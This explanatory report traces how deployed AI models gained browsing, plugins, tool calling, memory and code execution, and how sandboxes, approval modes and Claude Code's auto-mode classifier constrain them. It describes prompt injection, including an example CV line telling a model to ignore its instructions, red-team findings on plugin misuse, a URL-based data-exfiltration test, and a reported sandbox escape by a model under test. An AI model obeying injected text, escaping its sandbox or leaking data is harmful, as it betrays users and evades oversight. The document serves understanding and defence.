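# How fast deployed AI models gained tools, memory and execution rights, and who foresaw it

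## What it means to give a model tools, memory and execution rights

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made such a program available to the general public. At first it could only reply with text, and could not open a web page, run a program or recall what a user had typed the week before. As of December 2026, widely sold AI products can do all of this. They can also operate computers by reading the screen and clicking, and some start work without an immediate request, using email and other accounts that users have connected.

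People wrote about giving AI tools, memory and execution rights long before it happened. Some theorists expected careful builders to keep a powerful AI in a box instead, cut off from the outside world except through a narrow, guarded channel. Individual forecasters put dates on parts of the change, and survey panels answered questions about other parts. Comparing their expectations with what happened requires clear terms, because "AI can send email now" could mean that the program became more capable or only that someone connected it to a mail account.

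### Capability and affordance

Suppose a model can write an email with the right facts in the right tone. That is a capability, something the model can do well if it has the means. If the model has no mail account, a person has to paste the text into a mail program and send it. Connecting the model to an account lets it send the email itself. Nothing inside the model has changed, but it has gained an affordance, which is something a deployed model has both the permission and the equipment to do. A grant is the act of giving a model an affordance. A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use, either in a product or through a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests.

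Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, make the distinction more exact by sorting capabilities into sets. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. For a system that knows how to browse but has no internet connection, browsing is only an absolute capability. Reachable capabilities also include what the system could gain by using its current affordances. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could find a calculator page and get the sum right. New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but don't change the absolute one. From here on, "capability" without an adjective means absolute capability.

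The calculator case matters when counting grants because one grant can bring others with it. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a general browser if the user supplies a login, or through code execution with the right access keys. Withholding the Drive tool therefore does little to restrict access if the company grants the browser.

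*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions. A system may have enough technical access to a social media site to read posts but lack the authorisation to publish any, or it may have the authorisation but no access to the site. In either case it can't post, so "affordance" as used here requires both access and authorisation.

### One tool call, step by step

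A model only produces text, so something has to turn the text into action. That something is the tool call: structured text from a model that ordinary software reads and carries out, returning the result to the model. The software around the model is its scaffold. A guide for programmers, OpenAI's *Function calling*, follows a question about the weather in Paris through the process:

1. The scaffold puts a description of the tool into the prompt, alongside the user's question. The description gives a name (get_weather), a line on what the tool is for, and the details it needs, here a location.
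2. In place of an answer, the model emits a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and the location, Paris.
3. The scaffold recognises the text as a call and runs the matching code, which looks up the weather and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees.
4. The scaffold sends everything to the model again: the description, the question, the call and the result.
5. The model writes its answer, that it is 25 degrees in Paris, or emits another call, and the scaffold returns to step 3.

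The description in step 1 is ordinary text. OpenAI bills it like the rest of the prompt, and it takes up part of the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, liken such descriptions to the documentation that programmers write for one another. Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code runs on the customer's side or, for web search and some other tools, on Anthropic's servers. The loop continues until the model stops emitting calls or reaches any limit the scaffold sets on the number of rounds. An agent is a model in a scaffold that pursues a goal over many such steps, choosing its own tool calls.

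A new affordance often needs no new model. Someone writes a description and some code that sends an email, and the model can send email the next time it runs. A shared format makes this easier still. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares its format with USB-C, the plug that fits many different devices. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that developers had built for the protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. AI coding programs helped write 62% of the new servers (the small programs that offer tools to agents) in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an outside service can carry out an operation the model could otherwise only describe, with no change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.

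When a tool does require extra training, that training has taken little computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such additions using a measure they called "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computation C is given a tool, and a model without the tool would need C′ to get the same test score, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those tests was above 20. Teaching Toolformer its tools took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training. For WebGPT, a model with a web browser, the figure was about 0.01%. Agent scaffolds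 needed no training, though one of them increased the computation needed to run a model on a programming test about 80-fold. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had no great confidence in any single estimate of gain, but they trusted the overall pattern more.

The benefit of a tool still depends on the model using it. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own formats for shell commands, file editing and desktop control, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than equivalents that customers build themselves. Davidson and colleagues also observed that many additions start to help only when a model is large enough, and a mail account is of little use to a model that writes to the wrong person. Capability therefore strongly affects when a grant becomes worthwhile, but a developer still has to decide to make it, and the date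 of that decision has to be predicted separately. Forecasters who extrapolated from the size of training runs were predicting only capability. Davidson and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the literature on AI forecasting had paid little attention to anything added after training.

### Five kinds of grant

The mildest form of access lets a model read outside information by searching the web, opening a page or querying a database. Its answers can then draw on facts newer than its training, but also on text written by strangers, which is the main source of trouble with this kind of access.

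The next step is to let a model write to outside services. Sypherd and Belle imagine a meal assistant for a pescatarian. It can recommend a dinner using a tool that retrieves recipes, but it needs a tool that places orders to buy the ingredients. Stein calls tools that place orders "action tools", a broad category that also includes email, payments, file editing and control of a whole computer. Stein found that action tools' share of all tool use, measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

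Execution rights are permission for a model's output to run as code or commands on a computer. They are unusually broad because a program can do whatever the computer it runs on allows. Stix and colleagues warn that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, since in practice no person is in the loop any longer. Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, is similarly broad because the model can click on anything that is open, even if each click makes only a small change.

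Giving a model persistent memory usually does not change the model itself. Software stores a note about a user or a task and gives it back to the model as text in a later conversation. Sypherd and Belle explain that ChatGPT's memory works this way, with the model saving what seems useful for future conversations. They suggest keeping only facts that make sense on their own and will stay relevant. The meal assistant should store a nut allergy, but not that there was rice in the cupboard on Tuesday.

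The last kind is starting work unprompted. The loop above began with a person's question, but a timer or an event such as an incoming email can also prompt the scaffold to call the model. This is a minor technical addition, but it matters because there may be nobody watching who would notice a mistake.

These capabilities are listed roughly in order of increasing consequence. A memory that holds only a user's nut allergy is clearly less consequential than execution rights. Products also combine these capabilities, and the combinations carry risks that the individual capabilities do not.

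### Sandboxes, approval steps and prompt injection

Developers usually attach conditions when they grant an affordance. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. An approval step makes an agent wait for a person to allow its next action. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes the two as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. In the strictest mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the default mode for local work, it can edit files within a set workspace and run routine commands there without asking, but needs approval to go further. Users can also choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

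One of OpenAI's reasons for the sandbox is "approval fatigue". Someone who has to confirm every harmless command will presumably stop reading the commands, and an approval step doesn't protect anyone if the person always clicks yes. In its consumer agents, OpenAI reserves the step for more consequential actions. According to *Understanding prompt injections*, it often designs these agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase.

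Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions placed in text it reads, such as a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well obey. David C traces the weakness to how a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. An attacker can get in at step 4 of the tool call, when whatever the tool returned, including a stranger's web page, joins the same stretch of text as the user's request.

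SQL injection was a similar attack on databases, and programmers found a proper fix because database software can keep commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks there may never be such a fix for language models. Training and filtering make the attack harder without ruling it out, so the harm depends on what the model can do. If it only reads, an attacker can make it give a wrong answer. If it can also call tools, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. David C finds it attractively simple to cut a model's privileges, whenever it processes someone's text, to those that this person would have. But an email assistant would then lose its privileged tools when reading mail from strangers, and could no longer do much of what people want from it.

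### Dating a grant

An affordance usually becomes available in stages. It may start as a research prototype, which a developer describes or demonstrates but outsiders cannot use. In a limited preview, invited testers or people on a waiting list can use it. At general availability, any customer can use it, though they may need a paid plan. Once it is on by default, users have it unless they turn it off.

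ChatGPT's memory shows how much the choice of stage matters. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) is dated 13 February 2024, and an update of 3 June 2025 on the same page records that free users were beginning to get an improved version, which also drew on their recent conversations. A prediction that chatbots would remember their users by the end of 2024 was right by the first date and wrong by the second. The gap of almost sixteen months partly reflects a change in the feature itself, and not just in who could have it. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that in most of the world the improved version came on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, while users in the European Economic Area and some neighbouring countries saw a prompt first.

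Third-party tools can also change the date on which a model counts as having gained a capability. Stein notes that an unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on 5 December 2024, while Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025 and OpenAI followed for ChatGPT that August. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by counting only publicly accessible products and leaving out limited pre-releases.

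From here on, each date includes its release stage. If a forecast doesn't specify a stage, the fair comparison is with general availability, including on paid plans, because that is what most people mean when they say a product can do something. A launch limit is a restriction that a developer places on an affordance at its first release. Dating its end needs the same care, because it may end for everybody or only for users who change a setting, as with full access in Codex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that restrictions at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence about the boundaries that will hold later.

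### Three tests of a forecast

We can judge a forecast by whether it named the affordance, got the date right, and described what people would use the affordance for. A forecast can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

A forecast must be specific to pass the naming test. "AI will act in the world" is too vague to be wrong. A prediction that models would write email as well as people do is about capability and doesn't cover access to mail accounts. A forecast can also misjudge the pace by being too early or too late. If a development came in 2025, a person who expected it in 2023 was off by two years, and a person who expected it in 2035 was off by ten.

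How people use agents is the easiest part to overlook. A hypothetical 2021 forecast that by 2025 AI agents would act through people's online accounts, chiefly to book travel and shop, would have had the right affordance and a defensible date. But it would have been mostly wrong about use, since software development made up 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of the downloads. The evidence for this is thin, because Stein's data cover only public tools and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool.

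## Web browsing and ChatGPT plugins

Reading the web is the mildest of the five grants and was among the earliest. OpenAI had a language model searching the web in 2021, almost a year before it released ChatGPT. The public got similar tools in early 2023, first from Microsoft and then from OpenAI, which also released plugins that let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. People adopted browsing far more readily than plugins.

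### WebGPT, a prototype from 2021

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that could search the web before answering. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) wanted the model to give paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions. They used Microsoft's Bing search engine to find documents and concentrated on teaching the model to use it.

WebGPT browsed the web entirely through text. At each step the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it had reached and a few other details. This summary was the model's only record of what it had already done. The model replied with one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, jump to the top or go back. It could also quote a passage, which the software saved as a reference with the page's title and domain name. Two further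 commands ended the browsing, one to start writing an answer and the other to skip a question as nonsense or controversial. The software ignored any other text but still counted it as an action towards a limit, which was 100 in the main tests. Unless it had skipped the question, the model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

GPT-3 could not do this without training, because it could not produce commands in the required format. Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people judged which of two model-written answers was better, and used most of them to train a separate model to predict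 such judgements. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating.

Judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally get a model past 50%, so Nakano and colleagues credited the comparisons. New judges, given minimal instructions and answers with the citations removed, preferred WebGPT's answers to the most upvoted Reddit answers 69% of the time. WebGPT did less well on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. It sometimes relied on very poor sources, and told one questioner that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought".

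Nakano and colleagues also wrote that a model with live web access could, if it were able to fill in forms, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Further training might reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They rated the risk from WebGPT as very low because it could only send search queries and follow existing links, and its capabilities seemed far below what it would need to get around those limits. They thought the burden of proving such access safe should rise as models improved, and OpenAI repeated this in its summary for general readers. Some safety researchers, however, found it alarming to connect a language model to the internet at all.

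WebGPT was a prototype that never became a product. Researchers at Facebook had published work on a model with search-engine access about six months earlier. The public got something similar only fourteen months after WebGPT. Running costs may have been one reason for the delay, because generating 64 answers to keep one would have been expensive with millions of users.

### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chat window (Microsoft, 2023). It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT, and its answers drew on current search results and linked to their sources. Bing Chat could plan a holiday and provide booking links, but the user had to make the bookings. The launch was a limited preview on desktop computers. Anyone could try sample queries but had to join a waiting list to do more.

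The waiting list lasted less than three months. On 4 May Microsoft (2023) opened Bing Chat to anyone with a Microsoft account and reported more than half a billion chats in the first 90 days. Although Microsoft still called it a preview, 4 May 2023 is a fair date for the general availability of a chatbot that reads the web. The number of chats indicates strong demand for Bing Chat as a whole but does not measure how many conversations needed the web.

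ChatGPT still had no web access when Bing Chat launched, although many ChatGPT users thought it did. In March 2023 Willison, a software developer, was still trying to persuade people that it could not open a web address. If a user pasted one in, the model could write a convincing summary of a page it had never read, and these users mistook that capability for web access. Willison conceded that it was hard to convince anyone who had apparently watched ChatGPT read a page.

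### The plugin launch of March 2023

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first outside tools, which it called plugins, on 23 March 2023. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), named twelve outside companies that had built the first ones:

- Expedia and KAYAK, for travel
- Instacart, for groceries
- OpenTable, for restaurants
- Klarna and Shopify, for shopping
- Slack, for workplace messages
- Wolfram, for mathematics and data
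- Zapier, for linking other applications together
- FiscalNote, for legal and political information
- Milo, for organising family life
- Speak, for language learning

OpenAI added a web browser and a code interpreter of its own, and published the code for a plugin that searched a user's documents.

To build a plugin, a company needed an interface through which other software could use its service, a description of that interface in OpenAPI, an existing standard format, and a manifest, a short text file that described the plugin to ChatGPT. Most of the partners already had the interface. OpenAI's example manifest, for a to-do list, contains one name and description for people and another for the model, along with the address of the OpenAPI document, the login method, and legal and contact details. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT's scaffold put the plugin's documentation into the prompt,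 like any other tool description.

Building a plugin required no machine learning, and Willison (2023) built one the day after the launch to answer questions about data published with a tool called Datasette. Users had to install and enable each plugin themselves and, according to a guide from the MIT Sloan business school, could use at most three in one session.

OpenAI limited ChatGPT's browser to GET requests, which fetch web pages. Submitting a form usually requires a POST request, so ChatGPT could read a shop's website but not submit its order form. OpenAI wrote that this reduced the safety risks without eliminating them. One remaining risk is that the web address in a GET request can carry private text to the site's owner. The browser also ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems, used Bing's filter against harmful content, and followed robots.txt files, which list the pages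 that automated visitors should avoid.

The partners' plugins could make changes on outside services, whereas the browser could only read web pages. OpenAI said that the plugins could take "safe, constrained actions" when a user explicitly asked, and mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses. ChatGPT gained the ability to act on outside services on the same day as the ability to read the web. The browser could open almost any page, but plugins could make changes only on services whose owners had chosen to offer them.

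OpenAI knew about the main dangers of plugins before releasing them. Its staff and outside testers had tried to misuse the system (red-teaming) and found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse information users sent to them. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, to show users more clearly when a plugin was running, and to justify a gradual release. At first, only a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list got access.

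In the post, OpenAI also predicted that open standards would emerge for how applications present themselves to AI models, and it offered its own format as an early attempt. It gave no date and did not predict whose standard would succeed.

### Browsing is withdrawn and returns

According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began rolling out browsing and third-party plugins on 12 May 2023, and planned to reach all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, over the following week. Both were experimental beta features that users had to switch on in their settings. Since any subscriber could do so, May 2023 counts as general availability for both, seven weeks after the limited launch.

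OpenAI disabled browsing on 3 July, soon after releasing it, because users who asked for the full text of a web page might get it. In a help article quoted by CMSWire, Michael Schade of OpenAI wrote that the company was acting "to do right by content owners". The concern was presumably about articles that publishers sell or support with advertising. Before the launch, OpenAI had named prompt injection and fraudulent email as dangers, but neither led to the withdrawal.

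Browsing returned for Plus users on 27 September, after a twelve-week interruption, and came out of beta on 17 October. A prediction that ChatGPT would browse the web by the middle of 2023 would have been right in June but wrong in August, while browsing was unavailable. The interruption makes little difference to predictions measured in years, but it shows that a company can quickly withdraw a feature when it has a reason to.

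### Why third-party plugins saw little use

Third-party plugins never left beta. The earliest sign of trouble came in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023), an account of a meeting between OpenAI's chief executive and about 20 developers. Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, reported Altman as saying that plugins other than browsing did not yet seem to have product-market fit, meaning enough customers who wanted them and kept using them. Altman suggested that many companies that thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

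Humanloop took the account down at OpenAI's request, but copies survived and other writers discussed it. Rickard (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, was already responding to the judgement in it on 7 June, less than four weeks after the beta began to reach all subscribers. OpenAI did not publish usage figures, so the evidence consists of Altman's reported remark, a few users' experiences and what the company did next. In a comment also titled *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison, a developer, said the remark matched Willison's own habits, which were to use browsing and the code interpreter every day but not to keep using any third-party plugin.

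Rickard offered several explanations. GPT-4, the model behind plugins, often picked the wrong plugin or could not reliably make several calls in a row, and nobody had yet built a plugin that people felt they needed. If so, better models and plugins would fix the problem. But Rickard also doubted that chat was a good way to use such services, and a more reliable model would not help much with that. Someone who knows which flight they want can book it with a few clicks on the airline's site, while anyone still undecided will find it hard to steer a chatbot towards a good choice.

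### Function calling and the end of plugins

Developers at the meeting with Altman wanted to use plugins from their own software, and Altman told them not to expect that soon. In June 2023 OpenAI gave them function calling instead. As in the earlier Paris weather example, the developer's own program carries out the model's requests.

The change shifted control over what a model could do from OpenAI to developers. OpenAI had run the scaffold for plugins, kept the store and set the browser's limits. Function calling let anyone who paid for access to the model connect it to a database, a mail server or a payment system, and decide whether a person had to approve each action. Restrictions on ChatGPT's own browser did not apply to products built this way. Function calling suited companies that wanted the model inside their apps, and it became an ordinary selling point. OpenAI advertised strong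 performance at function calling in the release notes for GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model released in July 2024.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was replacing plugins with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code. It introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen the same day, and that just before Christmas it emailed plugin developers to ask them to turn their work into GPTs. GPTs could still call outside services through a feature called actions. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reported that OpenAI told users GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, but some developers said plugins were better.

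Gizmodo suggested that security was partly behind the change. Researchers had told *Wired* that an attacker could use plugins to steal someone's chat history, obtain personal information or run code on their machine. A security motive would fit the red team's warnings, but OpenAI said it made the change because users and builders had adopted GPTs.

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. A post on the company's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, gives both dates, and Zapier, one of the twelve launch partners, passed them on to its customers. The store held about a thousand plugins during the beta. Plugins had lasted just over a year, but ChatGPT could still call outside services because GPTs with actions were already available.

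### The Model Context Protocol

Developers still lacked a common format, so a developer who wanted several AI products to use the same calendar might have to write a separate connection for each. In November 2024, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for such connections, twenty months after OpenAI had predicted that one would emerge.

In the protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a company's files, and a client is the part of an AI product that connects to servers. The client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and required inputs. The client passes these to the model and sends the server any call the model makes. The server then runs the tool and returns the result. A sample request in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post names the method (call a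 tool), the tool (search) and the input (otters). The model's role is the same as in function calling. The protocol standardises the exchange between the AI product and the tool, so one server can work with many products.

In early versions, the client and server began with a greeting to agree on a protocol version and on what each could do. The server then usually issued a session number that the client had to attach to later requests. This was awkward for large services that spread traffic over many machines, because each request had to reach a machine with access to the session's records. An earlier Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes the extra equipment this required, including a shared store of session records. The version of 28 July 2026 removed the greeting and the session number. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any machine can answer.

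The same version changed how a tool pauses to ask the user something. The server replies that it needs more input and lists its questions, and the client sends the original call again with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to show users the cost of a new project before creating it, and to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. The company that owns the tool builds these approval steps, whereas in Codex the maker of the agent does.

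Adoption has been rapid. By late July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day as the new version, gave a more cautious figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Anthropic's directory listed more than 950 servers, and the company said millions of people used them every day. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit again each time they build or test a program. The growth rate and competitors' behaviour are more informative. OpenAI adopted the protocol in 2025, according to DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all supported the 2026 version.

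### Plugins return

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI opened a new Plugin Directory in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now contain written instructions for a type of task, connections to outside accounts, or both, and the connections can use Anthropic's protocol. Users on every plan can open the directory, although individual plugins have their own requirements. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant. In September OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs, which had replaced the old plugins, and help people move their GPTs to the new plugins.

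OpenAI let ChatGPT act through other companies' services in March 2023, less than four months after releasing it, although use followed late. Anyone who had expected AI companies to hold back such access for years was wrong. The launch partners were a bad guide to how people would use plugins. A forecaster who looked at Instacart and Expedia and predicted that people would soon shop through a chatbot would have named the capability correctly but been wrong about its use. The closure of plugins in April 2024 was misleading too, because outside tools were spreading quickly again within about a year, in another company's format.

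It is hard to tell which of the explanations from 2023 was right, because two things changed over the same period and download counts cannot separate their effects. Models became much more reliable at calling tools, which fits Rickard's account of GPT-4's failures. The setting also changed. Most of the tool downloads in Stein's data are for software development, and programmers mostly use these tools inside their own coding software, which is close to what Altman said companies wanted. The consumer uses from the original launch are only now being tried again. On 10 August 2026 OpenAI began to offer restaurant reservations to ChatGPT users on every plan, through booking services that included OpenTable, a partner from March 2023.

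## Running code, from a sealed sandbox to the user's own computer

The plugin launch of March 2023 also gave ChatGPT its first execution rights. OpenAI's code interpreter let the model write a program, run it and read the output inside a sandbox with no internet connection. Three years later, coding agents were running commands on people's own computers, and a quarter of sessions in one popular agent started with almost all approval prompts turned off.

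### The code interpreter

The code interpreter let ChatGPT do arithmetic by writing and running Python code instead of predicting the digits of the answer. OpenAI recommended the tool for mathematics, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats.

The code ran on OpenAI's servers, behind a firewall, with some temporary disk space. Users could upload files and download the results. A session lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit, so later code could use what earlier code had produced.

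OpenAI's main worry was that code written by a model might have unintended effects in the outside world. It capped each session's computing resources and blocked internet access. It conceded that the block made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff" and offered plugins as the safer way to connect a model to outside services. Unlike a plugin, a program with an open connection can try to contact any machine on the internet.

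OpenAI released the code interpreter to all subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan on 7 July 2023, according to *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’...* (Pastis, 2023), though the company told users the rollout would take a week. This was 15 weeks after the limited launch and four days after OpenAI withdrew browsing. The code interpreter still ran in a closed sandbox.

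The limits applied only to OpenAI's product. Open Interpreter, a free program from the same year, asked the user to approve model-written code and then ran it on the user's own computer with full internet access.

### The sandbox opens, in places

In July 2024 the code interpreter still could not contact the internet. This was a nuisance for programmers because most Python projects use packages, which are ready-made code from a public library. Willison's *pip install GPT* described a workaround by the developer Nico Ritschel, who built a custom GPT that called an outside service to fetch a package. The service split the package into pieces small enough for ChatGPT to accept, and ChatGPT saved them to the code interpreter's disk. The model then followed written instructions to join the pieces and install the package. OpenAI had granted outside calls and code execution separately, but together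 they let ChatGPT install packages from the internet, which the network block seemed to rule out.

By January 2026 OpenAI had loosened the sandbox's restrictions. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that ChatGPT could run commands in Bash, a language for typing instructions to a computer, and could write and test programs in ten more languages. It could also install packages through a relay that OpenAI controlled and download files from the web into the sandbox. Free accounts had these features too. Willison found no announcement of them, so their release date is uncertain by some months.

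Other outgoing connections remained blocked. Willison tested whether an attacker could extract private text by having ChatGPT put it into a web address and download from that address. The download tool rejected any address that ChatGPT had not already opened in the conversation. Willison then tried the browsing tool, which allowed a short made-up address but blocked a longer one containing the earlier conversation.

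Real internet access came in a separate product, ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 for subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Willison (2026) found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that model-written code in the cloud version could copy projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, install packages and contact outside services. In ordinary chats, the network block of March 2023 was still in place at the end of August 2026, more than three years later, and even the ability to install packages seemed to have gone again.

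A closed sandbox can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had left its sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

### Coding agents with the user's files and shell

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reached outside users in the first half of 2025. Both began in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The user starts the agent in a project's folder and describes a task. The agent reads the files, edits them, runs the project's tests, reads the errors and tries again.

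Moving the agent to the user's computer eliminated the temporary disk without anyone relaxing a rule about it. The agent works on the user's files, so its changes remain after the session ends. It also works in the user's shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and without a sandbox its commands can do nearly anything the user could do by typing.

Codex users could already turn off approvals before mid-2025. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, matches the three presets from that period to the current settings. "Suggest" roughly matches today's strictest mode, and "auto-edit" roughly matches the default. "Full-auto" let Codex work in the project folder without asking for approval, but still inside the sandbox. OpenAI named the setting for full access "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", or "yolo" for short.

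OpenAI kept the network block of 2023 as a default that customers can change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's machine have no network access unless the user approves it or changes the settings. The cloud version can go online during setup to install what the project needs. It then deletes any passwords and keys supplied for setup, and the agent works offline unless the customer has allowed access to the whole internet or to a list of sites. Codex can still search the web, but by default its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions.

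In July 2026 OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT desktop app for Windows and Mac on every plan, including the free one, as SiliconANGLE reported. ChatGPT Work also gained a local mode in the same app. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* describes this mode as essentially Codex with the programming details hidden, working directly across the user's files and applications. ChatGPT users who were not programmers could now let a model run code on their own computers, a little over three years after the code interpreter launched.

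### What Claude Code runs, asks about and blocks

Claude Code has several permission modes, and the user can switch between them during a session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
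| Plan | Reading files, and commands that pass an automatic check | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Whatever passes an automatic check | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user has approved in advance | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated computing environments |

Manual mode was originally the default. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers (announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

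In auto mode, Anthropic puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter:

1. Claude Code looks at the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one allowing the project's tests, takes effect at once. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let almost anything through.
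2. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks. The exceptions include the project's version history, scripts that run whenever a terminal opens, and Claude Code's own settings.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether the action may run.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

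The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise persuade the classifier that a bad action was fine. The classifier also doesn't see web pages or other tool results, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate check scans those before Claude reads them. In the March version, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking, and reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged.

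By default, the classifier lets Claude fetch information from the web and install packages that the project already lists. It blocks Claude from downloading a program and running it straight away, sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or merging code that no person has approved. It also stops Claude from starting another agent that has neither a sandbox nor approval steps. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. If a user tells Claude not to push (send its changes to the shared copy of the project), the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction.

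These defaults have already loosened. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a project's main branch, the version everyone works from, as a way of bypassing review, and made an exception only for the branch Claude was working on. By November, Claude could push to the main branch by default if the changes themselves raised no problem.

A few actions need a person's approval even in bypass mode, such as a command to delete the user's home folder or the whole disk. In the terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. Recent versions let users in bypass mode turn off this prompt too, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

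### Why Anthropic replaced the prompts

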